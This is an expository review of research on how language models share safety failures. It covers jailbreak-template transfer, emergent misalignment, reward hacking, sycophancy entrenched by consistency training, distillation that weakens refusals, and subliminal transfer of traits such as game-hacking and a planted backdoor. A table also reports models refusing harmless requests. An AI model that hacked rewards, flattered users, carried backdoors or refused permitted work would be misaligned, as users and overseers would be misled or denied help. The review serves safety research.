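Even the same seed doesn't reproduce a model's weak points. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the base models twice more with the same seed, starting values and data order. Graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, and in test runs the weights began to differ at the first training step. After post-training, models from the original run and the two reruns correlated at 0.844 on average, only slightly above the 0.814 for different seeds on that mix. A lab that lost its base model and rebuilt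 it with the same settings would probably find noticeably different weak points.

Many of the prompts combined a harmful request with one of 91 jailbreak templates. The template that worked best on one model also worked best on a copy with reordered post-training data in 67% of pairs. When the second model came from another pretraining run, this fell to 27%. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the other template did better on a model from another run about a quarter of the time. So if a lab ranks templates by testing a single model and uses that ranking to decide which attacks to defend against first, its priorities will partly reflect the quirks of one run.

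Still, 0.779 is a high correlation for models that share only their post-training, architecture and size. About 22% of the prompts reliably got past a typical model. If two models with different pretraining data failed independently, about 4.7% of prompts would reliably get past both. The actual share was 12.7%, which is 2.7 times as high. Only 0.4% of cases involved a prompt that nearly always got past one model and almost never got past the other.

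Some of this agreement arises because certain prompts are hard for almost any model, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts. For 1,212 of the prompts, Chang and colleagues could estimate how well each template worked on a given model and how hard each request was for that model to refuse, and then subtract both effects. After the subtraction, the correlation on these prompts fell from 0.741 to 0.365 for models with different pretraining data, but stayed at 0.946 for copies of one run. We can't tell from this how much of the removed agreement came from the recipe, because shared safety training could itself make a template work on every model.

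The agreement also limits how much a second model helps as a safeguard. Suppose a system answers only when neither of two models refuses. The researchers predicted that a pair from separate pretraining runs would eliminate at least 1.5 times as many reliable jailbreaks as a pair of copies, but it eliminated 1.28 times as many.

Models from separate runs seem to judge the harmfulness of prompts similarly but differ in when they refuse. For 21 of the 25 mixes, an internal measure of a prompt's harmfulness agreed almost perfectly across runs, while internal signals for refusal differed much more. In one experiment, Chang and colleagues replaced one internal value per prompt in a model with the value from another run. This closed about half of the gap between a pair of models from separate runs and a pair of copies.

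### How often a model fails

Two models can fail on different prompts and still have the same overall failure rate, so Chang and colleagues also studied why the average rate differed between models. They attributed 49% of the variance to the pretraining data, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the order of the post-training examples. The pretraining data may therefore have the largest effect on how many prompts cause failures, even though it had little effect on which ones did.

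That ranking is uncertain. The 95% interval for the data's share runs from 12% to 70%, and when a second classifier judged the answers, the shares were 23%, 49% and 28%. A firmer result is that a single model is a poor guide to the typical result of its recipe. When the researchers compared two pretraining mixes using one model from each, 23% of the comparisons ranked the mixes in the opposite order from the six-model averages. If two labs run the same recipe once each and get scores a few points apart, the difference could easily be due to chance.

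### What the shared safety data explain

All 150 models had the same post-training, so the main experiment can't show how much of their agreement came from it. In a smaller experiment that helps address this, Chang and colleagues used the three base models from one pretraining mix and replaced Tülu 3's safety examples in SFT with the same number from other public collections, including some of NVIDIA's. The safety examples made up 110,800 of the 866,138 in that stage. They kept the rest of SFT and all of DPO the same.

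The table separates the two sources of jailbreak prompts, WildJailbreak and HarmBench, because the results were so different.

| What the two models share | All prompts | WildJailbreak | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and safety data | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.983 |
| Safety data, but not the run | 0.814 | 0.854 | 0.773 |
| Pretraining run, but not the safety data | 0.558 | 0.390 | 0.821 |
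| Neither | 0.470 | 0.339 | 0.684 |

For models from separate runs, changing the safety data lowered the correlation on WildJailbreak prompts from 0.854 to 0.339, but on HarmBench only from 0.773 to 0.684. The drop was probably larger on WildJailbreak because the original models were all trained on its training prompts. Sharing safety data apparently makes models fail alike on the kinds of prompt the data cover, but has much less effect on other kinds.

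The main finding is that the pretraining run matters more than the pretraining data if post-training stays fixed. Across all prompts combined, however, changing the safety data made more difference than changing the run. The researchers had predicted that models from the same run would still correlate above 0.811 after the safety data changed, but the correlation was 0.558. They therefore limit their claim about pretraining runs to models with the same post-training.

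The new safety data also roughly halved the average failure rate, from 49% to 25%, although the researchers had expected it to rise. Two labs could both truthfully say they follow Tülu 3, with the same stages, algorithms and settings, yet one could have twice the other's failure rate because it chose different safety examples.

Even the pairs in the bottom row share their pretraining data, 87% of their SFT examples and all of DPO, so 0.470 doesn't measure how closely models with unrelated recipes would agree. The experiment also used only one pretraining mix for its main results and one alternative set of safety data.

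The classifier missed many refusals, and a correction based on human labels lowers the average failure rate in the main experiment from 53% to 28%. These errors don't seem to have created the main pattern, since it also appeared when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. Refusal is also a narrow measure, because an answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless to someone who wants to do harm.

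The models are also tiny by current standards. The pattern held at 150 million, 300 million and one billion parameters, but training larger models takes a lot of compute. Another team used about 15,000 GPU-hours for a single pretraining run at seven billion parameters. Large labs use far more reinforcement learning than these experiments did, which could make their models' failures either more or less alike.

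### Narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour

Other experiments start with a training choice known to cause a failure and test whether it causes the same failure in other models. In the best-known example, emergent misalignment, training a model to behave badly on a narrow task can make it misbehave broadly. Betley and colleagues described this in 2025.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested how far this holds across models. They fine-tuned 17 models from OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, NVIDIA and DeepSeek on subsets of 32 data sets, most with 1,000 examples. Ten of the data sets each taught one bad habit in one field, such as giving overconfident financial forecasts or flattering users who ask for business advice. A language model had screened these examples and kept only those a safety reviewer would be unlikely to flag. Some of the other data sets were harmless,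 and some mixed bad examples into real post-training data.

Each model then answered multiple-choice questions about 16 kinds of failure, including deception, power-seeking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Chen and colleagues counted a failure as emergent only if the model chose the bad option significantly more often than before and the increase exceeded that model's usual drift after harmless fine-tuning.

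Among the 12 weaker models, failures emerged in about a quarter of the combinations of model, data set and failure (574 of 2,336). A data set that caused one kind of failure usually caused several. In GPT-4.1, for example, each of the ten targeted data sets had its strongest effect on the habit it was meant to teach, but also increased others. So emergent misalignment isn't limited to one company's models.

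Chen and colleagues also estimated that the data set explained 33% of the variation in outcomes, the model 19% and the kind of failure 8%. The remaining 40% combines measurement noise with differences in how particular models responded to particular data sets. If those differences account for much of it, the same data can be harmful to one lab's model and harmless to another's.

These experiments used deliberately planted bad examples, which a lab would try to avoid. But a model can also pick up bad habits from flawed rewards. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) linked broader misalignment to reward hacking during the kind of reinforcement learning used for real products. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a case of narrow training generalizing in the wild. Anthropic's study is more realistic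 than fine-tuning on planted examples, and it suggests that labs could share a failure without sharing data if they train on tasks with similar loopholes. But evidence from one developer can't establish that other labs' models would respond the same way.

### One training step with opposite effects

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) examines how consistency training affects faults a model already has. This common kind of training teaches a model to give similar answers when the wording of a prompt or the sampling method changes. In one version, the model writes three answers and is trained on the one it is most confident in, so no human labels are needed. The recipes for Llama and DeepSeek-R1 use related methods to select from a model's own answers.

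The researchers fine-tuned seven open-weight models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, to have one of four faults, then applied seven consistency methods and measured the fault again. In the sycophancy tests, a user gave a wrong answer to a simple arithmetic problem and asked whether it was right. The last column below shows results for activation consistency training, which makes a model's internal activity on a misleading prompt match its activity on a neutral one.

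| Fault | Runs in which consistency training reduced it | Average change with activation consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points |
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 points |
| Relying on a misleading clue | 50% | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points |

A natural explanation would be that selecting answers by score favours bad answers for some faults and good ones for others. Africa and Mani proved that if the probability of misalignment rises with an answer's score, then choosing the highest-scoring of several answers to train on selects more misaligned answers than choosing at random, and the effect grows with the number of candidates. If the probability falls with score, selection has the opposite effect.

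In practice $\eta$ varied little, ranging only from 47% to 56% in one test with a 70-billion-parameter model. Training on single unselected answers reduced reward hacking about as well as choosing among several. The researchers conclude that most of the benefit comes from training the model on its own text, which shifts its behaviour in general. Selection may still matter for sycophancy, which hardly changed when models trained on single unselected answers but increased by 7.8 points when they trained on revised drafts. Sycophantic answers also tended to follow one template of praise and agreement, while reward hacks varied widely, so pressure to be consistent may reinforce sycophancy but disrupt reward hacking.

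The starting model also made a big difference. Consistency training increased sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in the Llama base models but left it almost unchanged in the versions Meta had already post-trained. In exploratory tests at 70 billion parameters, with one run per condition, it eliminated emergent misalignment but increased reward hacking, the reverse of its usual effect in smaller models. Earlier researchers had found that activation consistency training reduced sycophancy, but they started with ordinary models that mostly gave honest answers to neutral prompts. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so the training reinforced sycophancy.

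Two labs can therefore adopt the same consistency method and get opposite results. The method matters less here than how each model behaved beforehand, so a lab would learn little from a rival's safety tests unless it knew how the rival's model behaved before that step.

As a side effect, scores for complying with harmful requests rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113. Many kinds of further fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so consistency may not be the cause. All four faults were artificial, and models that acquire a fault naturally may react differently.

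### Quirks that come from pieces of the data

Labs assemble post-training data from many separate collections, and some failures arise when a model learns accidental patterns in one of them. Murray and colleagues call this chunky post-training. They searched for odd behaviour in Tülu 3 and used its public data to find the likely source.

One collection, CoCoNot, teaches a model to question false assumptions. About 250 of its prompts ask when a person invented something that someone else invented, and the correct response points out the mistake. Tülu 3 learned to reject true claims in the same format. When Murray and colleagues asked it when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he didn't invent it.

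They then tested the cause by training models with different amounts of this data. Removing the false-invention examples or adding examples that confirm true facts made the models reject true facts less often. Removing the rest of CoCoNot also helped, which suggests that the collections interact. Every trained version still rejected false claims more than 90% of the time, so the models kept the intended skill.

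Other quirks lowered benchmark scores. In one mathematics collection, many prompts used LaTeX, a formatting language, and most answers called a Python library that Tülu 3 can't run. Adding LaTeX to ordinary mathematics problems made the model call the library 50% more often and invent the library's output, and accuracy fell. This behavior persisted after DPO and RLVR. In another test, the researchers reformatted logic problems to look like Tülu 3's data extraction exercises. Tülu 3 gave much shorter answers and its accuracy dropped by 14%, while Qwen2-7B, which hadn't trained on that data, barely changed.

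Qwen2's result ties the failure to the data rather than the question format. Another base model trained on Tülu 3's data would probably have the same failure, but the result doesn't show this. Chang and colleagues' models could be used to test it, since they all trained on CoCoNot in the main experiment and the weights are public. The test would need very easy facts, because a model with one billion parameters may not have learned who invented the lightning rod.

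Murray and colleagues also searched for similar failures in leading models from late 2025. Each search found 75 prompts, and the table shows the percentage of them that produced the failure.

| Model | Writes code when nobody asked | Wrongly contradicts the user | Refuses a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 52 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 39 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32 | 9 | 1 |
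| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 23 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 4 | 13 | 100 |
| Tülu 3 | 47 | 85 | 97 |

These rates are far higher than in everyday use, because the search kept the prompts that worked best. It also built its prompts from features of Tülu 3's training data, which could make Tülu 3 look worse than the others. Even so, models from the same company did not always behave alike. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 almost never refused the harmless requests found for it, while the company's Haiku and Sonnet models always did, as did GPT-5.1 and Grok. Without access to the closed labs' data, outsiders can't tell whether the refusals have a common source or whether each lab made a similar mistake.

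### Predicting one model's failures from another's

Chen and colleagues measured how much can be learned from other models. They asked three leading language models to forecast whether a data set would cause a given failure in one of the five strongest models in their study. They scored the forecasts by AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case where the failure emerged than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

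With only a description of the model and a sample of the data, the forecasters scored between 0.57 and 0.64. When they could also see what the same data had done to weaker models, they scored between 0.72 and 0.76. Most of the gain came from the first weaker model, and scores stopped improving after about seven. So it is worth testing a recipe's data on a weaker model first, but a forecaster that uses the results will still rank about a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order.

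Much of that success may also come from knowing which failures are common. A forecast based only on how often each kind of failure had emerged in other experiments scored nearly as high, at 0.713, although it can't distinguish a dangerous data set from a safe one.

Chen and colleagues' own forecaster did best, at 0.801, without seeing any results for the data set in question. An AI agent reads the data and rates how strongly and how broadly they encourage misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combines those ratings with how common the failure is and how often the target model already chose the bad option. Only the last input depends on the target model, and it added little, so the forecaster mostly identifies hazardous data and is little help in predicting which of two models the data will harm more.

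The forecasts are about answers to multiple-choice questions after brief supervised fine-tuning, which is very different from predicting what an agent will do after a full post-training run. When another AI model questioned versions of GPT-4.1 in conversations of up to 30 turns, the researchers couldn't clearly distinguish the fine-tuned versions from the original.

They also tried using the forecasts to clean a data set. Their system flagged 244 of 1,000 ordinary chatbot conversations as risky and removed them. Training Qwen3.5-4B on the rest increased misaligned answers by 0.9 percentage points, compared with 4.1 points when 244 conversations were removed at random. For GPT-4.1, random removal did slightly better, with an increase of 0.7 points compared with 1.2 for the system's selection. These effects are small, but a lab that borrows another's cleaned data would still need to check that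 the cleaning helps its own model.

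## Controlled experiments: does safe behaviour survive copying?

When a lab trains a student model on another model's answers, the student may end up safe because it learned caution from those answers, or because it was already cautious and the training did not change that. Neither outcome is guaranteed, because solutions to mathematics problems contain few refusals to learn from, and further training can weaken the refusals a model already has.

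### R1's students

As described earlier, DeepSeek distilled R1's reasoning into smaller models but skipped the reinforcement learning stage that had used a safety reward model. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these models. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 79% of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics benchmark. It also gave harmful responses to 82% of the prompts in StrongReject, a set of prompts that a safe model should refuse. The version based on Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses to 54%.

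The missing reinforcement learning stage can't be the whole explanation. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B also learned its reasoning from a larger model and, as Yamaguchi and colleagues note, skipped reinforcement learning. Yet it gave harmful responses to only 4.5% of the StrongReject requests in Lee and colleagues' tests. Its base model, teacher and distillation data all differ from those of R1's students, and any of these differences could explain the result.

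*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared four of R1's distilled models with ordinary chat models. On HADES, a set of harmful requests, the share handled safely fell from 80% to 20%. Results for other kinds of harm changed much less, or improved. The table gives percentages, and lower is better in every row.

| Measure | Chat models | R1's distilled models | s1.1 models |
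|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity under a neutral instruction | 17.7 | 20.3 | 41.9 |
| Stereotyped answers under a neutral instruction | 4.9 | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| Stereotyped answers under a general jailbreak | 1.8 | 8.8 | 6.9 |
| Private data leaked after examples of refusing | 22.4 | 5.1 | 82.7 |
| Private data leaked after examples of leaking | 96.5 | 49.7 | 88.2 |
| Refusals of simple moral questions | 0.5 | 32.0 | 82.7 |

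R1's distilled models were barely more toxic than the chat models and much better at protecting private data, but they agreed with stereotypes at least twice as often. They also refused a third of simple moral questions while answering most of the harmful requests in HADES, so they were not consistently more or less cautious.

Kini and colleagues class the s1.1 models separately, as products of supervised fine-tuning, but they are also R1's students because R1 wrote the solutions they trained on. They had only about 1,000 examples, compared with 800,000 for DeepSeek's own versions, and they started from chat models. In the same test, R1's students leaked private data at rates as different as 5% and 83%.

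The paper's summary chart shows all six kinds of trustworthiness getting worse, but it mixes results from three training methods. The fall in privacy, for example, comes from the s1.1 models.

A more serious problem with the comparison with chat models is that DeepSeek built at least two of the distilled models on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which are not the chat models that Kini and colleagues used as baselines. These students probably had little safe behaviour to begin with, so the drop from 80% to 20% on HADES shows that R1's samples didn't supply what ordinary chat training would have, not that distillation removed safe behaviour.

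### Harmless data can weaken refusals

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) examines what distillation does to a student that starts out safe. The experiments used pairs of chat models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. In each pair, the larger model taught the smaller one on Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 harmless instructions with answers written by people. Half of the training signal came from those answers and half from the teacher's probabilities for each next token.

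They also varied the chat template, the markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Some runs used the template in training and others used plain text, but they tested every model with the template. Training with the template raised harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, from 16% to 51% in the Gemma student. Training with plain text raised it only to 19%.

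In another experiment, the researchers gave the template to only the teacher or only the student. The figures are the percentages of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Student's format | Teacher's format | Llama on HarmBench | Gemma on SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | | 12.2 | 16.0 |
| Plain | Plain | 29.8 | 19.2 |
| Plain | Chat | 11.4 | 16.9 |
| Chat | Plain | 13.4 | 18.3 |
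| Chat | Chat | 39.8 | 51.4 |

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template mattered more than the teacher's outputs. They reason that the student's format determines which inputs its weights adapt to, whereas the teacher's format only shifts the probabilities the student is trained to match. Using the template only for the student did slightly more damage than using it only for the teacher, but the difference was one or two points. The large losses came when both models used the same format, and for Llama this included plain text. A student may learn less from a teacher given the prompt in a different format, and so stay closer to its starting point.

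Runs without a teacher are better evidence that the teacher's outputs matter little. When the Gemma student trained on Dolly's human-written answers alone, with the chat template, its SORRY-Bench rate rose to 53%, about the same as with distillation. Llama is a counterexample, because its HarmBench rate reached 22.5% without a teacher and 39.8% with one.

Training in plain text seems an easy safeguard to apply, but it has two drawbacks. The Gemma student improved much less at following instructions, rising from 22.4 to 23.6 instead of 30.2 on a measure of word overlap with reference answers. The protection also depended partly on testing in a different format from training, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can choose the format. Without the chat template, the same student complied with 41% of SORRY-Bench requests, up from 20% before distillation.

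*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports a similar drop without distillation. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model and a Mistral model on Dolly and on Alpaca, another general instruction set, after removing everything related to safety from the data. Harmfulness on SORRY-Bench increased in all four combinations of model and dataset. Changing only the random seed moved the result by up to nine points, far more than the gap between Budathoki and colleagues' student-only and teacher-only templates.

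When the Llama model trained on its own answers to the same questions, its harmfulness rose only slightly, so the damage came mainly from learning to write like someone else. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini became less harmful after fine-tuning on the same data, probably because OpenAI adds its own safety measures to its fine-tuning service.

The paper describes both open models as instruction-tuned but links to the versions that Meta and Mistral released without instruction tuning, so it is unclear which versions the researchers started from. If they used the linked versions, part of the increase could come from base models learning to answer questions at all, including harmful ones. Budathoki and colleagues definitely used chat models as students, so their results are the stronger evidence that harmless data can undo safety training.

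### Teaching safety through a teacher's reasoning

A lab can also try to copy safe behaviour on purpose. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, did this with deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used for gpt-oss-20b. They used seven reasoning models as teachers and six smaller chat models as students. They gave the teacher each harmful request along with the relevant safety policy, and used Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for harmful text, to discard unsafe answers. They then trained the student on the teacher's remaining reasoning and answers, leaving out the policy.

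Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training requests, but their students were not reliably safer. This gap is understandable, because the filter had already removed most of the difference between safer and less safe teachers, and the teachers were given the policy while the students were not. Most of the teachers were R1's distilled models, so their caution must have come largely from the policy and the filter. Teacher size mattered more for general ability. A 14-billion-parameter student lost about half of its score on general tests after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

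The students' remaining failures were inconsistent. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request, and for many requests where a single answer had been unsafe, most of the eight were safe. When a student answered unsafely, its token probabilities were also closer, as measured by KL divergence, to those it had before its safety training than when it answered safely.

This suggested a remedy, which is to generate eight answers and keep the one whose internal representation has moved furthest from the original model's. It cut successful attacks by 28%, 31% and 35% on three benchmarks. But it also lowered scores by 8% on school mathematics and 11% on general knowledge, and the model has to write eight answers instead of one. Keeping the answer the student was most confident in increased successful attacks by 46% to 87%.

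If a student's unsafe answers come from its starting model, two labs that teach the same safety reasoning to different starting models will produce models that fail in different ways. That fits Chang and colleagues' finding that models with the same post-training but different pretraining runs have different weak points.

### Repairing a distilled model

Lee and colleagues' repair method, ThinkSafe, relies on the fact that training a model on its own answers disrupts it least. They put an instruction before each harmful request, telling the student that the request is harmful and that the student should refuse it. The student writes its reasoning and a refusal, and Llama Guard removes anything unsafe. The student then trains on the remaining responses, without the instruction, along with its own ordinary answers to harmless prompts.

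Their theoretical argument for this is short. Let $p$ be the student's distribution of answers to a prompt, $\alpha$ the probability that one of its answers passes the filter, and $p^{+}$ the distribution of its answers that pass. For any distribution $r$ of passing answers, such as a teacher's,

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p) = -\log\alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^{+})$$

If the student passes the filter 20% of the time, the first term is $-\log 0.2 \approx 1.61$, whoever writes the training answers. The second term is zero only if the training answers have the same distribution as the student's own answers that pass the filter, so training on a teacher's answers nearly always requires a bigger change. The refusal instruction shifts the student's distribution slightly, so ThinkSafe's refusals are not exactly optimal either.

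The next table shows results for R1's 8B student. DirectRefusal trains the model to refuse with a fixed line of reasoning, SafeChain uses answers from R1 itself, and STAR-1 uses 1,000 examples selected from a larger teacher's reasoning about safety policies.

| Repair | Harmful on HarmBench | Harmful on StrongReject | Refuses harmless prompts | Reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 54.0 | 0.4 | 67.7 |
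| DirectRefusal | 32.4 | 0.6 | 50.0 | 62.9 |
| SafeChain | 44.5 | 46.3 | 1.6 | 64.1 |
| STAR-1 | 21.3 | 3.5 | 12.0 | 64.5 |
| ThinkSafe | 27.1 | 26.5 | 1.6 | 67.6 |

ThinkSafe halved the rate of harmful responses with almost no loss in reasoning. STAR-1 made this model considerably safer, but the model's reasoning score fell by three points and it refused one harmless prompt in eight. A developer who cares most about how the model handles harmful requests could reasonably prefer STAR-1.

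In the SafeChain row, training on R1 answers that had passed a safety filter did little to improve the safety of R1's student. It made Qwen3-8B much less safe, raising its harmful responses on StrongReject from 4.5% to 39%. If a lab's model is already safer than the teacher, training it on the teacher's answers can make it less safe, even when those answers have been filtered for safety.

Repairing a model with 0.6 billion parameters took about three hours, including writing the data, compared with 21 hours for reinforcement learning with GRPO. But the repair only brings out safety knowledge the student already has. It cut Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful responses on HarmBench from 35% to 9%, while R1's smallest student still gave harmful responses to 53% of HarmBench requests and 74% of StrongReject requests afterwards. That student may have had less safety knowledge to begin with.

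Llama Guard both filtered the training data and identified harmful responses in the tests, here and in Pathmanathan and Huang's experiments. A student that learned to give harmful responses Llama Guard misses would look safer than it is, so testing with a different classifier would make the results more convincing.

### Does unauthorized copying strip safeguards?

Critics of unauthorized distillation, including some who accuse Chinese labs of it, argue that the copy loses the original's safeguards. The experiments above involve only permitted copying, but permission doesn't affect what a student model learns. DeepSeek distilled its own model, R1, and the resulting models still answered most harmful requests.

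Which answers the copier collects should matter more. Someone who asks a closed model only for code and mathematics will get few refusals, so a student model trained on those answers has little chance to learn when to refuse. If the student starts from a chat model, as in Budathoki and colleagues' experiments, copying can also weaken the safeguards that model's developer built. So the claim is right that a copy can't be assumed to be safe, but "strip" is accurate only when the student starts from a chat model, because a base model has no safeguards to lose.

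Some of the teacher's behaviour does carry over to the student. Yamaguchi and colleagues took opening sentences from the Llama-based student's reasoning about a request for help with identity theft, and made the model continue from each one 15 times. Its average compliance score was 0.98 out of 1 when the reasoning began with the model itself trying to figure out how to commit the crime, and 0 when it began by noting that someone was asking how to do it. R1's Qwen-based student, continuing from the same sentences, scored 1.00 and 0.13.

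Both students may have learned from R1 to connect these openings with complying or refusing. But a model with a different teacher could well react the same way, since only one of the openings treats the request as somebody else's. If the shared teacher is the cause, R1's students learned from it how to refuse but did not reliably learn to do so, and an attacker who can control the first sentence of the reasoning could exploit both students.

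### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the experiments described so far, the trait being copied was, in principle, visible in the training data. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a model can also pass on a trait through seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original example. Cloud's team told a model that it loved owls, then asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the numbers alone. When they asked the copy for its favourite animal, it tended to say owls. A Qwen model trained on numbers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did not.

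A shared starting model matters because of how training changes weights. Suppose student and teacher both start with weights $\theta_0$, and training the teacher to have a trait has added a small change $\Delta_T$. On any prompt, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ records how each output responds to each weight. One small step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\Delta_S = \eta J^{\top}J\Delta_T$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Therefore

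$$\Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T = \eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student never moves away from the teacher's change and usually moves towards it, even if the prompts are about numbers. If the student and teacher start from different models, the argument no longer works, because most of the difference between their outputs has nothing to do with the trait.

In the owl experiment, though, only the teacher's instructions had changed, not its weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how the preference still reached the student. An instruction to love an animal shifts the model's internal activity in a consistent direction, and a student trained on the resulting numbers learns a similar shift. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. For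 four animals, the shift had no effect on what the model said, and students didn't pick up those preferences. Shifts found in Qwen were of little use for predicting Olmo 3's numbers, and vice versa.

Dubiński and colleagues showed that more worrying traits can pass between models too. They made a Qwen model cheat at a chess task that it could win only by hacking the game, then trained three copies of the original model on 100,000 number sequences written by the cheating one. The copies tried to hack in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original and at most 7% for copies trained on numbers from other teachers. In another test, a student partly learned a backdoor, a hidden rule that made the teacher answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. In a letter-counting test, a Qwen student improved from 27% to 60% after training with a Qwen teacher, but a Nemotron student learned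 nothing about the task from the same teacher. The researchers present these results as proof that such transfer is possible, not as an estimate of how often it happens in real products.

Later experiments have made the condition less strict. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the numbers experiment with small base models. They counted how often a student ended up with a stronger preference than every control student.

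| What teacher and student shared | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Not even the architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

A larger test had a similar result. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model instructed to love cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on these sequences then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000. Each setting had only one run. The paper also cites work in which traits passed between model families more easily through ordinary text than through numbers.

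Researchers also disagree about which training methods allow the effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it in its title to LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. Blank and colleagues saw it only with this kind of low-rank training. Tang and colleagues did transfer a preference when they trained all of a model's weights, but the model had just 160 million parameters.

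On-policy distillation, which labs now use to merge their specialist models, may pass on unintended traits more readily. When Tang and colleagues used it, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, even though they kept bears out of the text. Filtering the text wasn't enough because much of the preference passed through the teacher's probabilities for animal names, which the student receives at every position whether or not the word appears. Leaving animal names out of the training signal greatly reduced the transfer, but labs can't do this for a trait they don't know about.

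A lab that copies another lab's closed model usually gets the model's text without its full output probabilities, and trains a student built on a different starting model, so hidden traits should pass weakly, if at all. The risk of passing them on is greater within one lab's family of models, or between two labs that build on the same open-weight model and train on each other's data. None of these experiments tried to pass on a habit of refusing harmful requests, so they give no reason to expect safe behaviour to transfer in this hidden way.

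## Comparisons of released models: how alike are their errors?

Unlike the controlled experiments, comparisons of released models can cover hundreds of models, including ones people use every day. But researchers have to infer what those models share from company names, model families and whatever the labs disclose.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard supplied 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm supplied 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers measured how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions they both got wrong. This excludes the many questions on which two accurate models agree simply because both are right.

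| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement when both models are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Agreement expected from random wrong answers | 13% | 33% |
| Added if one company made both models | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added if they share a base architecture | 7.6 points | No data |
| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed on wrong answers more often than they would have by picking wrong answers at random. On Helm, accuracy made about six times as much difference to this agreement as having the same developer. A lab that picks the best available rival model as a second opinion may therefore get less independence than it expects.

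Some of that agreement could come from faulty questions. Both leaderboards draw on MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, and Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6.5% of the original questions contain some kind of error. If the answer key is wrong, two good models may both give the right answer, and the leaderboard will count it as a shared mistake. As models improve, such questions make up a larger share of their recorded errors.

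Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, or all but about four of roughly 3,100. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two. For comparison, two Llama models, one built on the other, agreed on 97%. The Google and Writer models match so closely that shared weights or a mix-up in the leaderboard's data seem more likely explanations than a shared recipe.

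In a third test, 20 models rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions. The errors of two models from different companies, measured against human ratings, typically had a correlation of about 0.65. The researchers then simulated 20 employers filling the same kind of job, each using a randomly chosen model and interviewing its top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if every employer had ranked applicants at random. Some of them were presumably a poor fit, so we can't count all these rejections as shared errors.

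Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that also takes account of how confident each model is:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that two models choose the same option if each chooses according to its own probabilities. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the same chance for two independent models with the same accuracies as these two. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and a positive score means they agree more often.

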